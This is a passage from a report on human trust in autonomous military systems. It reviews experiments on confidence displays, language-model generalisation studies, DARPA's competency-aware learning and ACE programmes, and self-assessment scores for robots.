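For the capability model, suppose the three searches require 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4 of a capability called "finding vehicles", and the landing requires 0.5 of a separate flying capability. Trust in each task starts at 1 minus its requirement. For Soh's model, suppose trust starts at the same levels, and similarity to the search under trees is 0.8 for the road, 0.7 for the snow and 0.1 for the landing. Suppose also that the success raises the score of the search under trees by 1, and that the S-shaped curve is the standard normal cumulative distribution. The figures below leave out the increase in certainty that Soh's model also includes.

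| Task | Trust before | After the success, Soh's model | After the success, capability model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck under trees | 30% | 68% | 100% |
| Truck on an open road | 70% | 91% | 100% |
| Truck on open snow | 60% | 83% | 100% |
| Landing in a strong wind | 50% | 54% | 50% |

For the truck on snow, the score starts at 0.25, which the normal curve converts to 60% trust. The success adds 0.7 × 1, raising the score to 0.95, or 83% trust. In the capability model, the success raises l to 0.7, above the 0.4 required for the snow task, so trust becomes complete.

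The operator would have learned less from a success on the easy road because it would have been less surprising. Bayes' rule would have moved the score by only about 0.43, and trust in the search under trees would have risen from 30% to 43%.

Suppose the recogniser's training images contained no snow, and it finds only 30% of trucks in snow. Both models predict that the operator will trust it more in snow after seeing it succeed under trees. If people do think this way, one real success under trees leads the operator to over-trust the recogniser in snow.

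The models differ more once the drone fails in the snow. In Soh's model, the failure lowers trust most for the snow search and less for the other searches. The capability model performs badly here. It lowers l from 0.7 to 0.4 because the drone has failed at a task that requires less than l. As a result, trust in the search under trees, where the drone succeeded, drops to 50%, while trust in the snow search, where it has just failed, stays at 100%.

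The smoother version avoids the absurd 100%, but it still cannot rate the snow task below the search under trees, because the operator has said that the snow task requires less. Adding a capability for "seeing in snow" would fix this, but someone would first have to suspect the problem.

### When the machine finds an easy task hard

In both models, people's ideas about difficulty and similarity can shape their trust, which is reasonable when those ideas also fit the machine. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) tested whether such ideas fit language models answering exam-style questions. It is a large study of how people generalise about learned systems, though it does not concern weapons.

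The researchers asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each participant how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They call the rule people follow in making this second estimate the human generalisation function. They collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and literature.

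For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change anyone's beliefs about the other. When beliefs did change, they followed consistent patterns. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, a small language model trained on the survey identified the pair that did 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the earlier answer was right. The model also predicted a 46% chance that a wrong answer would change people's beliefs, compared with 32% for a right answer.

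The models did not follow the same patterns. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked players' positions in a football puzzle, then failed an almost identical puzzle. It also worked out an economic quantity but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. People who had seen its correct answers had become more confident that it would correctly answer the questions it then failed.

Vafa and colleagues give an example in which a more capable model does worse in use because its user trusts it with too many tasks. One model can answer all arithmetic questions and nothing else, so its user gives it only arithmetic and it gets everything right. Another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Its user sees the advanced answers, assumes it can do all of mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of question. If the three come in equal numbers, it gets a third of them wrong. Its overall score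 is a weighted average, like the one for a mission, but here the user's beliefs help set the weights.

The researchers then compared eight language models with people's estimated beliefs. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched those beliefs best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When they scored the models for a cautious user, who would rely on one only when at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392.

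The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, and it was calculated from 500 sampled pairs of questions and beliefs estimated by a computer model. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how strongly people believed in answers that turned out to be wrong, a belief that averaged a little over 60% for both models. The result is therefore better evidence that people could not tell where either model would fail than that GPT-4 was much worse. Participants also saw only one answer each time, whereas an operator may see hundreds.

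The eight language models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current models. The mismatch also occurs in other systems. Shaya's radar recogniser, for example, did fairly well on most vehicle models from a steep angle but failed on ten others.

To decide what to test, a unit could ask operators before the trials which untried tasks they would confidently give to the system, and compare their answers with what the training data covered. The tasks to test first are those that operators think are easy but the training data barely includes.

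## Experiments that showed operators the machine's confidence case by case

If operators can see how likely a machine is to be right in each case, they have less need to guess from its record on other tasks. How much this helps depends partly on the operator's own skill. Suppose a recogniser is right on 90% of one half of its images and 60% of the other, averaging 75%. An analyst who is also right 75% of the time gains nothing from knowing that average. If each image came with a reliable confidence figure, the analyst could accept the recogniser's answers on the first half, identify the rest by eye, and be right 82.5% of the time. An analyst who is right 84% of the time would gain less, reaching 87%.

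### Pilots in simulated icing

Ice changes how an aircraft performs and handles, but these changes are hard to sense (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002). The icing sensors of the time mainly detected the ice itself, so pilots had no processed information about how it affected the aircraft.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a neural-network-based decision aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw a graph of the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time.

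The pilots with the graph had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, in which the aircraft loses lift. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) found that operators who were shown the aid's confidence also followed bad advice less readily. But many reported always rejecting advice when the aid's confidence was low, even though some of it was correct. Whether this is a good rule depends on how low the confidence is. If there are two options and the advice is right 60% of the time, a pilot who rejects it without checking will be right only 40% of the time.

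This experiment is the most direct evidence that showing confidence case by case can work better than giving an overall figure. It used qualified pilots and measured both whether they kept the aircraft flying and what they thought of the aid. The groups were small, though, and a pilot dealing with icing can see whether a response is working and try another, which isn't possible after firing a missile. The experiment also had no enemy trying to fool the aid.

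### A reliability display that people ignored

Okamura and Yamada also showed people a machine's current reliability, but it made little difference. Their volunteers used a web browser to fly a simulated drone along a road and look for potholes. At each checkpoint they could press "Auto" for an automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. They knew that manual inspections were right 75% of the time on average, and that automatic inspections were very reliable but that their reliability could vary with the weather.

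The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in clear weather. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm reduced visibility, and the inspection became no better than a coin toss. An indicator in the corner of the screen showed its reliability throughout, including the drop. Of the 194 participants, 116 got far enough for the researchers to analyse their choices.

The 28 people who had only the indicator hardly reacted to the storm. They inspected 15% of checkpoints by hand in clear weather and 22% in the storm, a difference that could be due to chance. People who looked for themselves in the storm were right about 86% of the time.

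For everyone else, the software also checked for over-trust, using the comparison between human and machine skill described earlier. It counted every press of "Auto" during the storm as over-trust. If a participant had done the same thing at either of the previous two checkpoints, the software gave a cue right after the press. Each group got one kind of cue: a red warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or a written message, "This choice might not be a good idea."

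| Cue | Inspected by hand, clear weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct answers, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

All four groups with cues inspected by hand significantly more once the storm began. During the storm, only the group with the written message inspected by hand significantly more than the group with no cue. The written-message group was also significantly better at telling damaged road from sound road, although the differences in the share of correct answers were not significant.

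Okamura and Yamada argue that over-trust can sustain itself, because people who keep delegating see little that would change their minds. People may have noticed the indicator fall without working out what it meant for their next choice. When a cue appears just after a bad choice, they don't have to work that out. The researchers think people might have learned to use the indicator in a longer experiment.

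The results are better evidence for the effect of the written message than for the effect of its timing, because the other three cues appeared at the same moments and had much less effect. No group saw the message at every checkpoint, or at random ones, so the experiment can't show how much the timing added. People may also have just obeyed the message, which would mean they had moved their trust from the drone to the software monitoring them.

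That software could determine when to intervene because the researchers had set the drone's reliability. A military version would have to estimate reliability, and a wrong estimate could lead operators to distrust a machine that was working. Some of the apparent over-trust may also have been haste, because by the researchers' timings, a participant who inspected every checkpoint by hand would have finished only about 20 of the required 22 before time ran out. In these respects the task was very different from combat, and the drone's inspection software was not a learned system.

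### Plans, reasons and uncertainty

A display can also show operators why the machine might be wrong, which gives them something to check. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people directed several unmanned vehicles with the help of a planning agent, a program that recommended Plan A for each mission and offered Plan B as the alternative. Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

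Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. One showed only the plans. A second added the agent's reasons, such as the speed and coverage of the vehicles it had chosen. The third also showed uncertainty by making parts of a diagram see-through and adding notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, gives the rates of correct acceptance and correct rejection. The last column combines the two rates, given that Plan A was right in five of every eight missions.

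| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who always chose Plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time. Reasons helped people accept good plans and reject bad ones, while the notes on uncertainty helped almost entirely with rejecting bad ones. The fuller displays did not slow people's decisions or increase their workload.

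Participants also trusted the agent's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the simplest, although the agent was no more reliable. Their choices show that they had become better at rejecting its mistakes, but from a questionnaire alone, the higher trust could look like over-trust. Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025 and found that 24 measured trust only by asking people about it, a method that would miss this difference.

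More information does not always help. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which an agent recommended changes to a convoy's route. People accepted fewer bad recommendations when they saw the agent's reasons, but the improvement disappeared when the display also gave the time of the report behind each recommendation. In another study by Selkowitz and colleagues, people understood a robot's situation best when they saw its predicted outcomes, and also showing its uncertainty did not improve their understanding further.

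Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people first answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction, then saw an explanation of it. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that showing more of how automation works greatly improved accuracy but also made people depend on it more.

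Of these experiments, Mercado's most resembles work in a command post, where an operator has information that the machine lacks. But its displays were always accurate. A learned system's explanations might be misleading or omit an important source of uncertainty, such as a kind of camouflage absent from its training data.

### When accurate confidence adds nothing

Tatasciore and colleagues later tested confidence labels in a similar task. Their 131 students chose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds to decide. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, the program also labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". These students had learned that the labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, which exactly matched the program's accuracy.

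The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust. By the published averages, students who saw the labels chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 84% for those who didn't.

Students used the confidence labels, but the benefits and harms cancelled out. They accepted 91% of the program's correct recommendations when it was highly confident and 87% when it was somewhat confident, but they caught only 64% of the mistakes it made with high confidence, compared with 74% of its other mistakes.

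The students also had little room to improve. In practice missions without the program, they had been right about 83% of the time. If they had accepted every highly confident recommendation and handled the rest as they did, they would have been right about 86% of the time, only a point better than their actual result. The experiment therefore shows that showing the program's confidence adds little when people can check most answers well for themselves. The pilots may have gained more because the effects of ice are hard to sense without help.

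Tatasciore and colleagues cite other work with mixed results. Alarms with several levels of urgency have helped people decide which alarms to act on. But in experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, people judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots, and seeing an aid's confidence did not help them use it better, whether the confidence appeared as a rating, as odds or as a percentage.

Half of the students' missions also came with a fuller display of the program's reasoning. With it, they decided about a second faster and accepted 91% of correct recommendations instead of 86%. The original table had swapped these two percentages, and *Correction* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2025) fixed the error. But the students caught almost the same share of wrong recommendations, 73% compared with 72%, whereas Mercado's participants had improved both at accepting correct recommendations and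 at catching wrong ones.

The confidence labels did not raise overall workload, which counts against the objection that such displays burden operators. They shifted effort toward the less certain cases. Students took 12.0 seconds on missions labeled somewhat confident and 10.3 on those labeled highly confident, and rated the former as harder work. Taking longer on uncertain cases is sensible when there is time, but these students had no other jobs to do, and a Patriot crew with a minute to decide might have no time to spare. A display can also change too fast to read. Taylor reports that his team had to slow theirs down because the autonomy reassessed its situation several times a second.

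### What people do with a probability

Even people who pay attention to a confidence figure may use it badly. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 students a simulated military task. The students saw a radar image for one second, then saw a detection aid's confidence that the image contained a target, then decided for themselves whether it did. The aid showed 75%, 50% or 25% confidence, and these figures matched how often targets were present.

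On clear images, the students reported a target in 77% of the images marked as 75% likely to contain one, 52% of those marked 50%, and 34% of those marked 25%. Spain and Bliss take this as a sign that people calibrated their compliance to the aid's confidence. But matching the displayed probability is a poor way to use it. The averages imply that students were right on about 70% of the images marked 75%, whereas they would have been right on 75% if they had ignored the images and reported a target every time. They were also right on about 70% of the images marked 25%, where they would have done better by always answering "no target".

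False alarms also rose with the aid's confidence. On clear images without a target, students reported a target 26% of the time when the aid showed 25% confidence and 63% of the time when it showed 75%. A unit would need to decide before the mission how much confidence is enough, based on how serious a false alarm would be.

The aid's reputation also changed how students interpreted the same number. Spain and Bliss told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete. When the images were poor and the aid showed 50%, students who had been told it was advanced reported a target in about 16 of 24 images, compared with about 13 for those told it was obsolete. Operators could similarly trust a new recogniser praised by its manufacturer more than an old one with the same accuracy.

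Designers could try to correct for the way people misjudge probabilities. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) started with a model whose confidence was accurate, then adjusted the confidence using prospect theory, an account of how people weigh risks and probabilities. People made better decisions with the adjusted version. The paper also cites a study in which people did better when an AI appeared more confident than it was. Exaggerating confidence could help people who rely on a machine too little, but it would be dangerous for anyone who already trusts it too much, and operators who discovered the exaggeration might stop believing the display.

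### When the displayed confidence is wrong

The displayed confidence was accurate by design in the experiments by Spain and Bliss and by Tatasciore's group. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so some of their high-confidence answers are wrong and some of their low-confidence answers are right. In an extreme case, the Air Force target recogniser was about 90% confident but right about 25% of the time.

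An inaccurate confidence display can be worse than none. Suppose an analyst working alone is right 84% of the time, and the recogniser marks half the images as 90% confident but gets only 70% of those right. If the analyst accepts its answers on that half and judges the rest alone, the analyst's accuracy falls from 84% to 77%. The display helps this analyst only if the recogniser's high-confidence answers are right more than 84% of the time.

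People can learn to correct for some errors of this kind. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only an AI's stated confidence and got better over repeated trials at predicting whether its answer was right. An operator could similarly learn that a particular recogniser is right only about 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

Learning to correct for a bias in the machine's stated confidence requires feedback, which operators often don't get, and a bias that stays the same. If a recogniser that reports 90% confidence is right 90% of the time over desert but only 25% of the time over snow, an operator who has learned to trust that number over desert will be badly misled by it over snow.

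## Machines that estimate their own chance of success before a mission

The confidence figures in those experiments appeared while people were doing the task. A commander choosing a machine for tomorrow's reconnaissance has to decide before the machine has any images to interpret. Several groups have therefore written software that uses a machine's past record or simulated runs to estimate in advance how well it will do at a whole task.

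### DARPA's competency programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme (CAML) in January 2019. According to DARPA's *CAML*, each learned system was to have a record of its abilities, the conditions in which it learned them, its resulting strategies, and the situations those strategies suited. Mission planners could then compare the available machines, decide how much autonomy to grant, and adjust a machine's behaviour to the conditions. StratML's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, a copy of the programme's call for proposals, gives "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly" as an example of a strategy a self-driving car might report.

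In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), the programme's manager, Jiangying Zhou, describes a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One reports that it can tell people from objects with 90% accuracy in such conditions and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy but has done the task fewer than 100 times.

The second car is the better choice despite its short record. If it was right 98 times out of 99, its true accuracy is probably above 94%. The first car was right 900 times out of 1,000, so its true accuracy is probably below about 92%. This comparison holds only if the earlier trials resembled tonight's drive, and the second car may have driven only on well-lit streets, in drizzle or better weather.

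SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging, and BAE Systems won CAML contracts worth $20.9 million in total. Charles River Analytics' *ALPACA* describes another team's work on a robot that navigates outdoors. DARPA planned three years of research and a year of demonstrations on military platforms, and now lists the programme as complete.

BAE Systems built a separate program, MindfuL, to audit a learned system. The company's *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020) says the first version could detect when the system entered an environment it had not trained for. Later versions were to produce statements for operators, such as that the system had navigated obstacles in rain only 100 times, with 80% accuracy, and that a person should take over.

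*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reports a test of BAE's approach in a simulated self-driving car. A neural network estimated the distance to obstacles from camera images, and the car had to manoeuvre around anything within 8 metres. The researchers generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

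The auditing software reduced each image to a few conditions that affected the network's performance, such as darkness. It also sorted the network's internal activity into recurring patterns, which the researchers call strategies. Other models then used the conditions to predict the network's strategy and accuracy. If the network responds to a night image with a pattern that normally goes with sunshine, the mismatch can serve as a warning that it is probably using the wrong strategy.

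The software identified more than 95% of the conditions that affected competence, and it predicted the network's strategy correctly 90% of the time. DARPA uses the term fidelity for its measure of whether a system's competence matches the prediction. The software's performance estimates scored 99% for fidelity when it could use everything it had learned about the conditions, but 80% when it had to summarise performance over a few combinations of conditions.

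That fall matters to operators because a mission briefing has to be a short summary. The test also took place entirely in simulation and did not measure whether anyone made better decisions with the software.

### Five parts of a machine's self-assessment

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, which a journal published in 2025, set out a more general method called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. DARPA was among the funders. "Self-confidence" here means a set of calculated scores, which cover five factors:

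- **Alignment with user intent:** how well the software has translated what the operator wants into a goal it can plan for.
- **Model and data validity:** how well the software's model of the world matches what happens in reality.
- **Solver quality:** how good the software's planning method is for this task.
- **Expected outcome assessment:** how the results the software expects compare with what the operator requires.
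- **Historical performance and experience:** what the machine's record on this and similar tasks suggests about the new one.

The running example is an autonomous truck that has to deliver doughnuts while a motorcycle gang hunts it through a road network. The truck's software models the task as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each result, and the reward or penalty for that result. A planning program then chooses the actions that should earn the most reward over time.

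Engineers supply this planner's model and it calculates its actions from that, so it is not a learned system. Israelsen and colleagues also cite work on learned agents that build their own model through practice. Outcome assessment works with both kinds of software if the model can generate realistic runs of the task. It is much harder to apply to a learned system that chooses actions directly from its inputs without such a model. The framework also assumes that the machine's perception works, so in its present form it could assess a drone's route planning but not its target recognition.

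### Turning simulated runs into a score

Outcome assessment works as follows:

1. The operator chooses a measure of success and sets a minimum requirement.
2. The software simulates the planned task many times.
3. It adds up the amounts by which runs exceed the requirement and divides by the total number of runs. This gives the average excess, U. It calculates the average shortfall, L, in the same way.
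4. It combines the two into a score: (U − L) / (U + L).

In its simplest form, the score is 1 if every run exceeds the requirement, −1 if every run falls short, and 0 if the excess and shortfall balance. Israelsen and colleagues also include a setting that makes the score react more or less sharply.

Suppose a drone must photograph ten sites along a reconnaissance route, and its software simulates the flight 100 times. In ten runs, jamming forces the drone to turn back after two sites. One commander needs photographs of at least five sites, and another needs at least seven.

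| Sites photographed | Simulated runs | Margin if five are required | Margin if seven are required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | −3 | −5 |
| 6 | 30 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 | 40 | +3 | +1 |
| 10 | 20 | +5 | +3 |
| Average excess, U | | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Average shortfall, L | | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Score | | 0.79 | 0.11 |

Both columns use the same drone and the same 100 runs, but the drone scores 0.79 for the first commander and 0.11 for the second. On a scale the group later used with volunteers, 0.79 is "very good" and 0.11 is "fair".

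The score is easy to mistake for a probability, but a higher score does not always mean a higher chance of meeting the requirement. The drone photographs at least seven sites in 60% of its runs. Suppose another drone photographs ten sites in 30% of its runs and six in the rest. It meets the second commander's requirement half as often, but scores slightly higher, at 0.125, because it exceeds the requirement by more when it succeeds. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that very different mixes of gains and losses can produce the same score.

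When only success or failure matters, they suggest comparing the number of successful runs with the number of failures. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the first drone would score 0.2 and the second −0.4. This version suits a commander who needs seven sites and has no use for extra ones.

A planner already calculates the average reward it expects, but that number means little to an operator, because an average hides the spread of results and engineers adjust the rewards until the machine behaves as they want. Outcome assessment compares the predicted results with a requirement that the operator can change, without altering the machine's plan.

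A low score does not always mean that the machine is bad at its job. In one delivery problem, a truck had the best plan possible under its model, but the task was hard. A gang caught the truck slightly more often than it reached its destination in 10,000 simulated runs, so the score was negative. In another case, the score was −1 on a fairly easy road network because the planner had not finished planning.

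The solver-quality score helps tell these cases apart by comparing the planner's expected results with those of a slower or more thorough planner that engineers trust. Running the trusted planner on every new task could take too long, so a learned model can estimate that planner's results instead.

In tests on a network of 13 road junctions, planners that looked six to ten steps ahead did about equally well. On a network of 45 junctions, planners that looked seven or ten steps ahead did much worse than a trusted one that looked 25 steps ahead. An operator who had seen such a planner only on the smaller network would have had no reason to expect this.

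Israelsen and colleagues worked out detailed calculations only for outcome assessment and solver quality. They describe how the other three factors might work and say that user intent is especially hard to check. A machine that misunderstands its orders could accurately estimate its chance of completing the wrong task.

### Deciding whether to use the machine

In one experiment, the group tested whether people make better decisions with these scores by having 255 online workers supervise the simulated doughnut truck. The workers saw a map showing the truck, the gang and the destination, then approved or cancelled the delivery. They earned money for successful deliveries and received a heavy penalty for captures and a light one for cancellations. Each worker saw the outcome score, the solver score, both or neither, with the scores expressed in words.

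People who saw both scores completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups and reported slightly more trust in the truck. Israelsen and colleagues take the small size of the increase in trust as a sign of reasonable calibration, but people's decisions are better evidence of calibration.

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had 155 online participants guide a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could switch between driving the robot themselves and letting it drive itself at any point during the task. Loose debris could push the robot off course when it was driving itself, and falling into a crater ended the task. Participants could see only the parts of the map near the robot or already explored.

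For some participants, the robot's software simulated the route 100 times before some tasks and rated its confidence as very bad, bad, fair, good or very good. Other participants got reports that the researchers had chosen at random, and everyone did some tasks without a report. Separately, the researchers made the robot drive well for some people and take many random steps for others.

Teams failed significantly less often with genuine reports than with none, a moderate effect. They also abandoned more tasks, probably because bad reports indicated dangers they could not see. Trust ratings did not rise significantly. People did more of the driving themselves when the report was bad or very bad, and left more to the robot when the report was good or very good.

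They also tended to follow the random reports. A score can therefore change what operators do even when it contains no information, so a wrong score is dangerous. The genuine scores in this experiment came from a program that had the map's true layout, which a real machine on a new mission would not have.

Another difficulty is that the bonus rules favored leaving the whole route to the robot over driving it by hand whenever the robot's chance of success was above 40%. Participants started each task with 5 points and lost all of them if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they gave up, and 0.1 for each step they drove by hand. Driving about 30 squares across the map by hand would leave them with 2 points, while leaving the whole route to a robot with a chance of success p would earn an average of 5p.

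The reports did not show people when the robot passed that mark. They were based on how the robot's expected reward compared with a threshold that the researchers had fixed, and the robot's rewards differed from the participants' bonuses. The word "good" could similarly mislead a military operator if the requirement behind it did not reflect how serious failure would be on that mission.

Israelsen and colleagues report similar findings from a study with a physical robot. Together, the experiments are fair evidence that accurate advance scores help people decide whether to use a machine. But the two described here used civilian participants, simple navigation tasks and planners that had not learned their behaviour from data.

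### Updating the score during a mission

A robot's pre-mission estimate of its chance of success goes out of date if the situation changes. Recalculating it continuously would take a lot of computing, so *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) adds a quick check for when a new estimate is needed.

Once a second, the software compares the robot's position with the range of positions its simulations predicted for that moment. It then calculates the surprise index, which is the probability of a deviation at least as large as the one it observes. Suppose the simulations predicted that the robot would be 10 metres along its route, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the robot is at 9.5 metres, the index is 0.62 and nothing looks wrong, but at 7 metres the index falls to 0.003.

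The software calculates this for each coordinate and uses the lowest result as its model-quality score. When the score falls below a threshold, the software simulates the rest of the task ten times from the robot's current position, including any obstacles the robot has since detected, and reports a new outcome score.

The researchers tested the check 20 times in each of three situations, first in simulation and then with a small wheeled robot in a laboratory, where sandbags provided the rough ground and a cardboard box blocked the path.

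| Situation | Average model-quality score, simulation | Average model-quality score, laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground that the model included | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected obstacle blocking the path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The score fell in both situations that the model had not predicted, though less sharply with the real robot. Each check took about 0.003 seconds, but calculating a new outcome score took 46 seconds. A higher threshold triggered more updates, which made the reported scores more accurate but used more computing time. A 46-second calculation would be too slow for the pilots' display, which estimated the chance of winning a dogfight in the next 30 seconds.

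The threshold also has to allow for ordinary variation, because even if a model's predictions were exactly right, the index for one coordinate would fall below 0.05 in 5% of checks, or about three times a minute. The averages near 0.9 suggest that the model in these tests predicted a much wider spread than the robot's actual positions showed. The wider spread prevents false alarms but could hide small problems.

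The researchers then ran ten demonstrations with Conlon, the first author, as supervisor. Each time, someone placed a box in the robot's path. The robot stopped, and its software reported very bad confidence in reaching the goal within 100 seconds. After Conlon steered the robot around the box by remote control, the software reported very good confidence, and he let the robot finish by itself.

The demonstrations show that the parts work together, but the supervisor had helped design the system, so that person's response is weak evidence of how other operators would respond. The box also carried a printed tag that helped the robot identify it. A drone that had lost speed for reasons its sensors could not detect would set off the check, but its new simulations would still leave out the cause, so it could get a good score while conditions were getting worse.

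### When the machine's model is wrong

The main objection to self-assessment is that the machine uses the same model to plan the task and to estimate its own chance of success. If the model is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too. The overconfident Air Force target recogniser had a similar problem.

In the reconnaissance example, the software simulated flights with a 10% chance of jamming. If the enemy has brought in more jammers and the true chance is 50%, the drone will photograph at least five sites on only 50% of its flights instead of 90%, and a correct model would give it a score of about −0.04 instead of 0.79. Running 10,000 simulations instead of 100 would reduce the margin of error around the 90% to less than one percentage point, but the estimate would still be 40 points too high.

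Israelsen and colleagues accept that a machine can at best detect what its designers built it to look for. They partly address this by reporting model quality separately, so that a poor model score casts doubt on a good outcome score. For the drone, this could work after a few flights. If jamming really affected 10% of flights, the chance of jamming on five or more of the first ten would be only about one in 600, so that many jammed flights would cast doubt on the model.

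But those flights would have to happen first. Israelsen and colleagues point out that the doughnut truck cannot check its model against experience before its first delivery in a new network. Conlon and colleagues have shown that a model-quality score can detect some errors once a robot is moving, but not that it can warn a commander before a first mission, when an advance estimate would be most useful.

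Software can also check for unfamiliar inputs before the machine acts on them, as BAE's auditing program does. As part of a research agenda, *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) argues that a warning should come before reliability falls, so that the system can withhold its answer or pass the decision to a person. BAE's results show that this approach can work in a simulated car when conditions resemble those the auditing software has analyzed.

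An unfamiliar input is only indirect evidence that a recogniser will fail, though. It may cope well with a new kind of road and fail on a scene that looks ordinary. Shaya's radar recogniser was trained on steep-angle images of most vehicle models, but not of ten others, so a check on the angle alone would have found nothing unusual when one of those ten appeared at a steep angle.

Another approach is to check the designers' assumptions while the machine runs, such as the assumption that its sensors are working or its roads are clear. Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex system may depend on so many assumptions that checking them takes more computing than the task itself. The designers also have to think of an assumption before they can program a check for it.

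The third reply is to let someone else assess the machine, either with a separate program or by comparing the machine's predictions with mission outcomes. One way to compare them is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A lower score is better.

The Brier score, for which lower is better, can reveal whether a machine's predictions distinguish one task from another. The earlier reconnaissance system succeeded on 97% of easy missions and 60% of hard ones, for an average of 89.6%. If it predicts that average every time, its Brier score is about 0.093. If it predicts the right rate for each kind of mission, its score improves to about 0.071. The drone that predicts a 90% chance of photographing five sites but succeeds half the time scores 0.41.

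A Brier score measures how accurately a machine predicts its own success, not how good it is at the task. A drone that fails every mission and always gives itself a zero chance of success gets a perfect score of 0, so an operator can rely on its predictions even though the drone can't do the task.

Outside assessment has the firmest basis of the three replies, because real results can show that the machine's model is wrong. Its value depends on where those results come from. BAE's auditor was separate from the neural network it assessed, but it learned about the network's competence from the network's own training images. Both programs could miss a fault that never appeared in those images. To find it, an assessor would need results from missions or tests that the machine's developers had not chosen.

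## Fighter pilots supervising AI-flown aircraft

In a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, a score calculated before take-off would be out of date within seconds, so a pilot who lets an AI do the fighting has to keep judging it while also attending to the rest of the battle. DARPA has studied trust in this situation through its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which it announced in 2019. According to DARPA's *ACE*, the programme aims to measure, calibrate, increase and predict people's trust in combat autonomy.

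In ACE, the pilot chooses the strategy, targets and weapons, and the AI manoeuvres the aircraft. DARPA planned for pilots to learn to trust an AI in dogfights before relying on it in fights beyond visual range. One pilot could eventually direct several uncrewed aircraft.

In August 2020, AI programs from eight teams fought each other in simulated dogfights, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. Five straight wins are consistent with a true win rate as low as 55% at 95% confidence. The aircraft had only guns, according to TWZ's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights*. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who then managed ACE, warned that earlier AI programs had coped badly with the move from simulators to real aircraft because some relied on quirks of the simulation.

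### Measuring trust from the back seat

To collect data on trust during flight, researchers had test pilots fly in an L-29, a two-seat jet trainer at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. An AI generated the flight commands, and a safety pilot in the front seat carried them out by hand. To the evaluation pilot in the back, whose trust the researchers were measuring, the AI appeared to be flying the jet.

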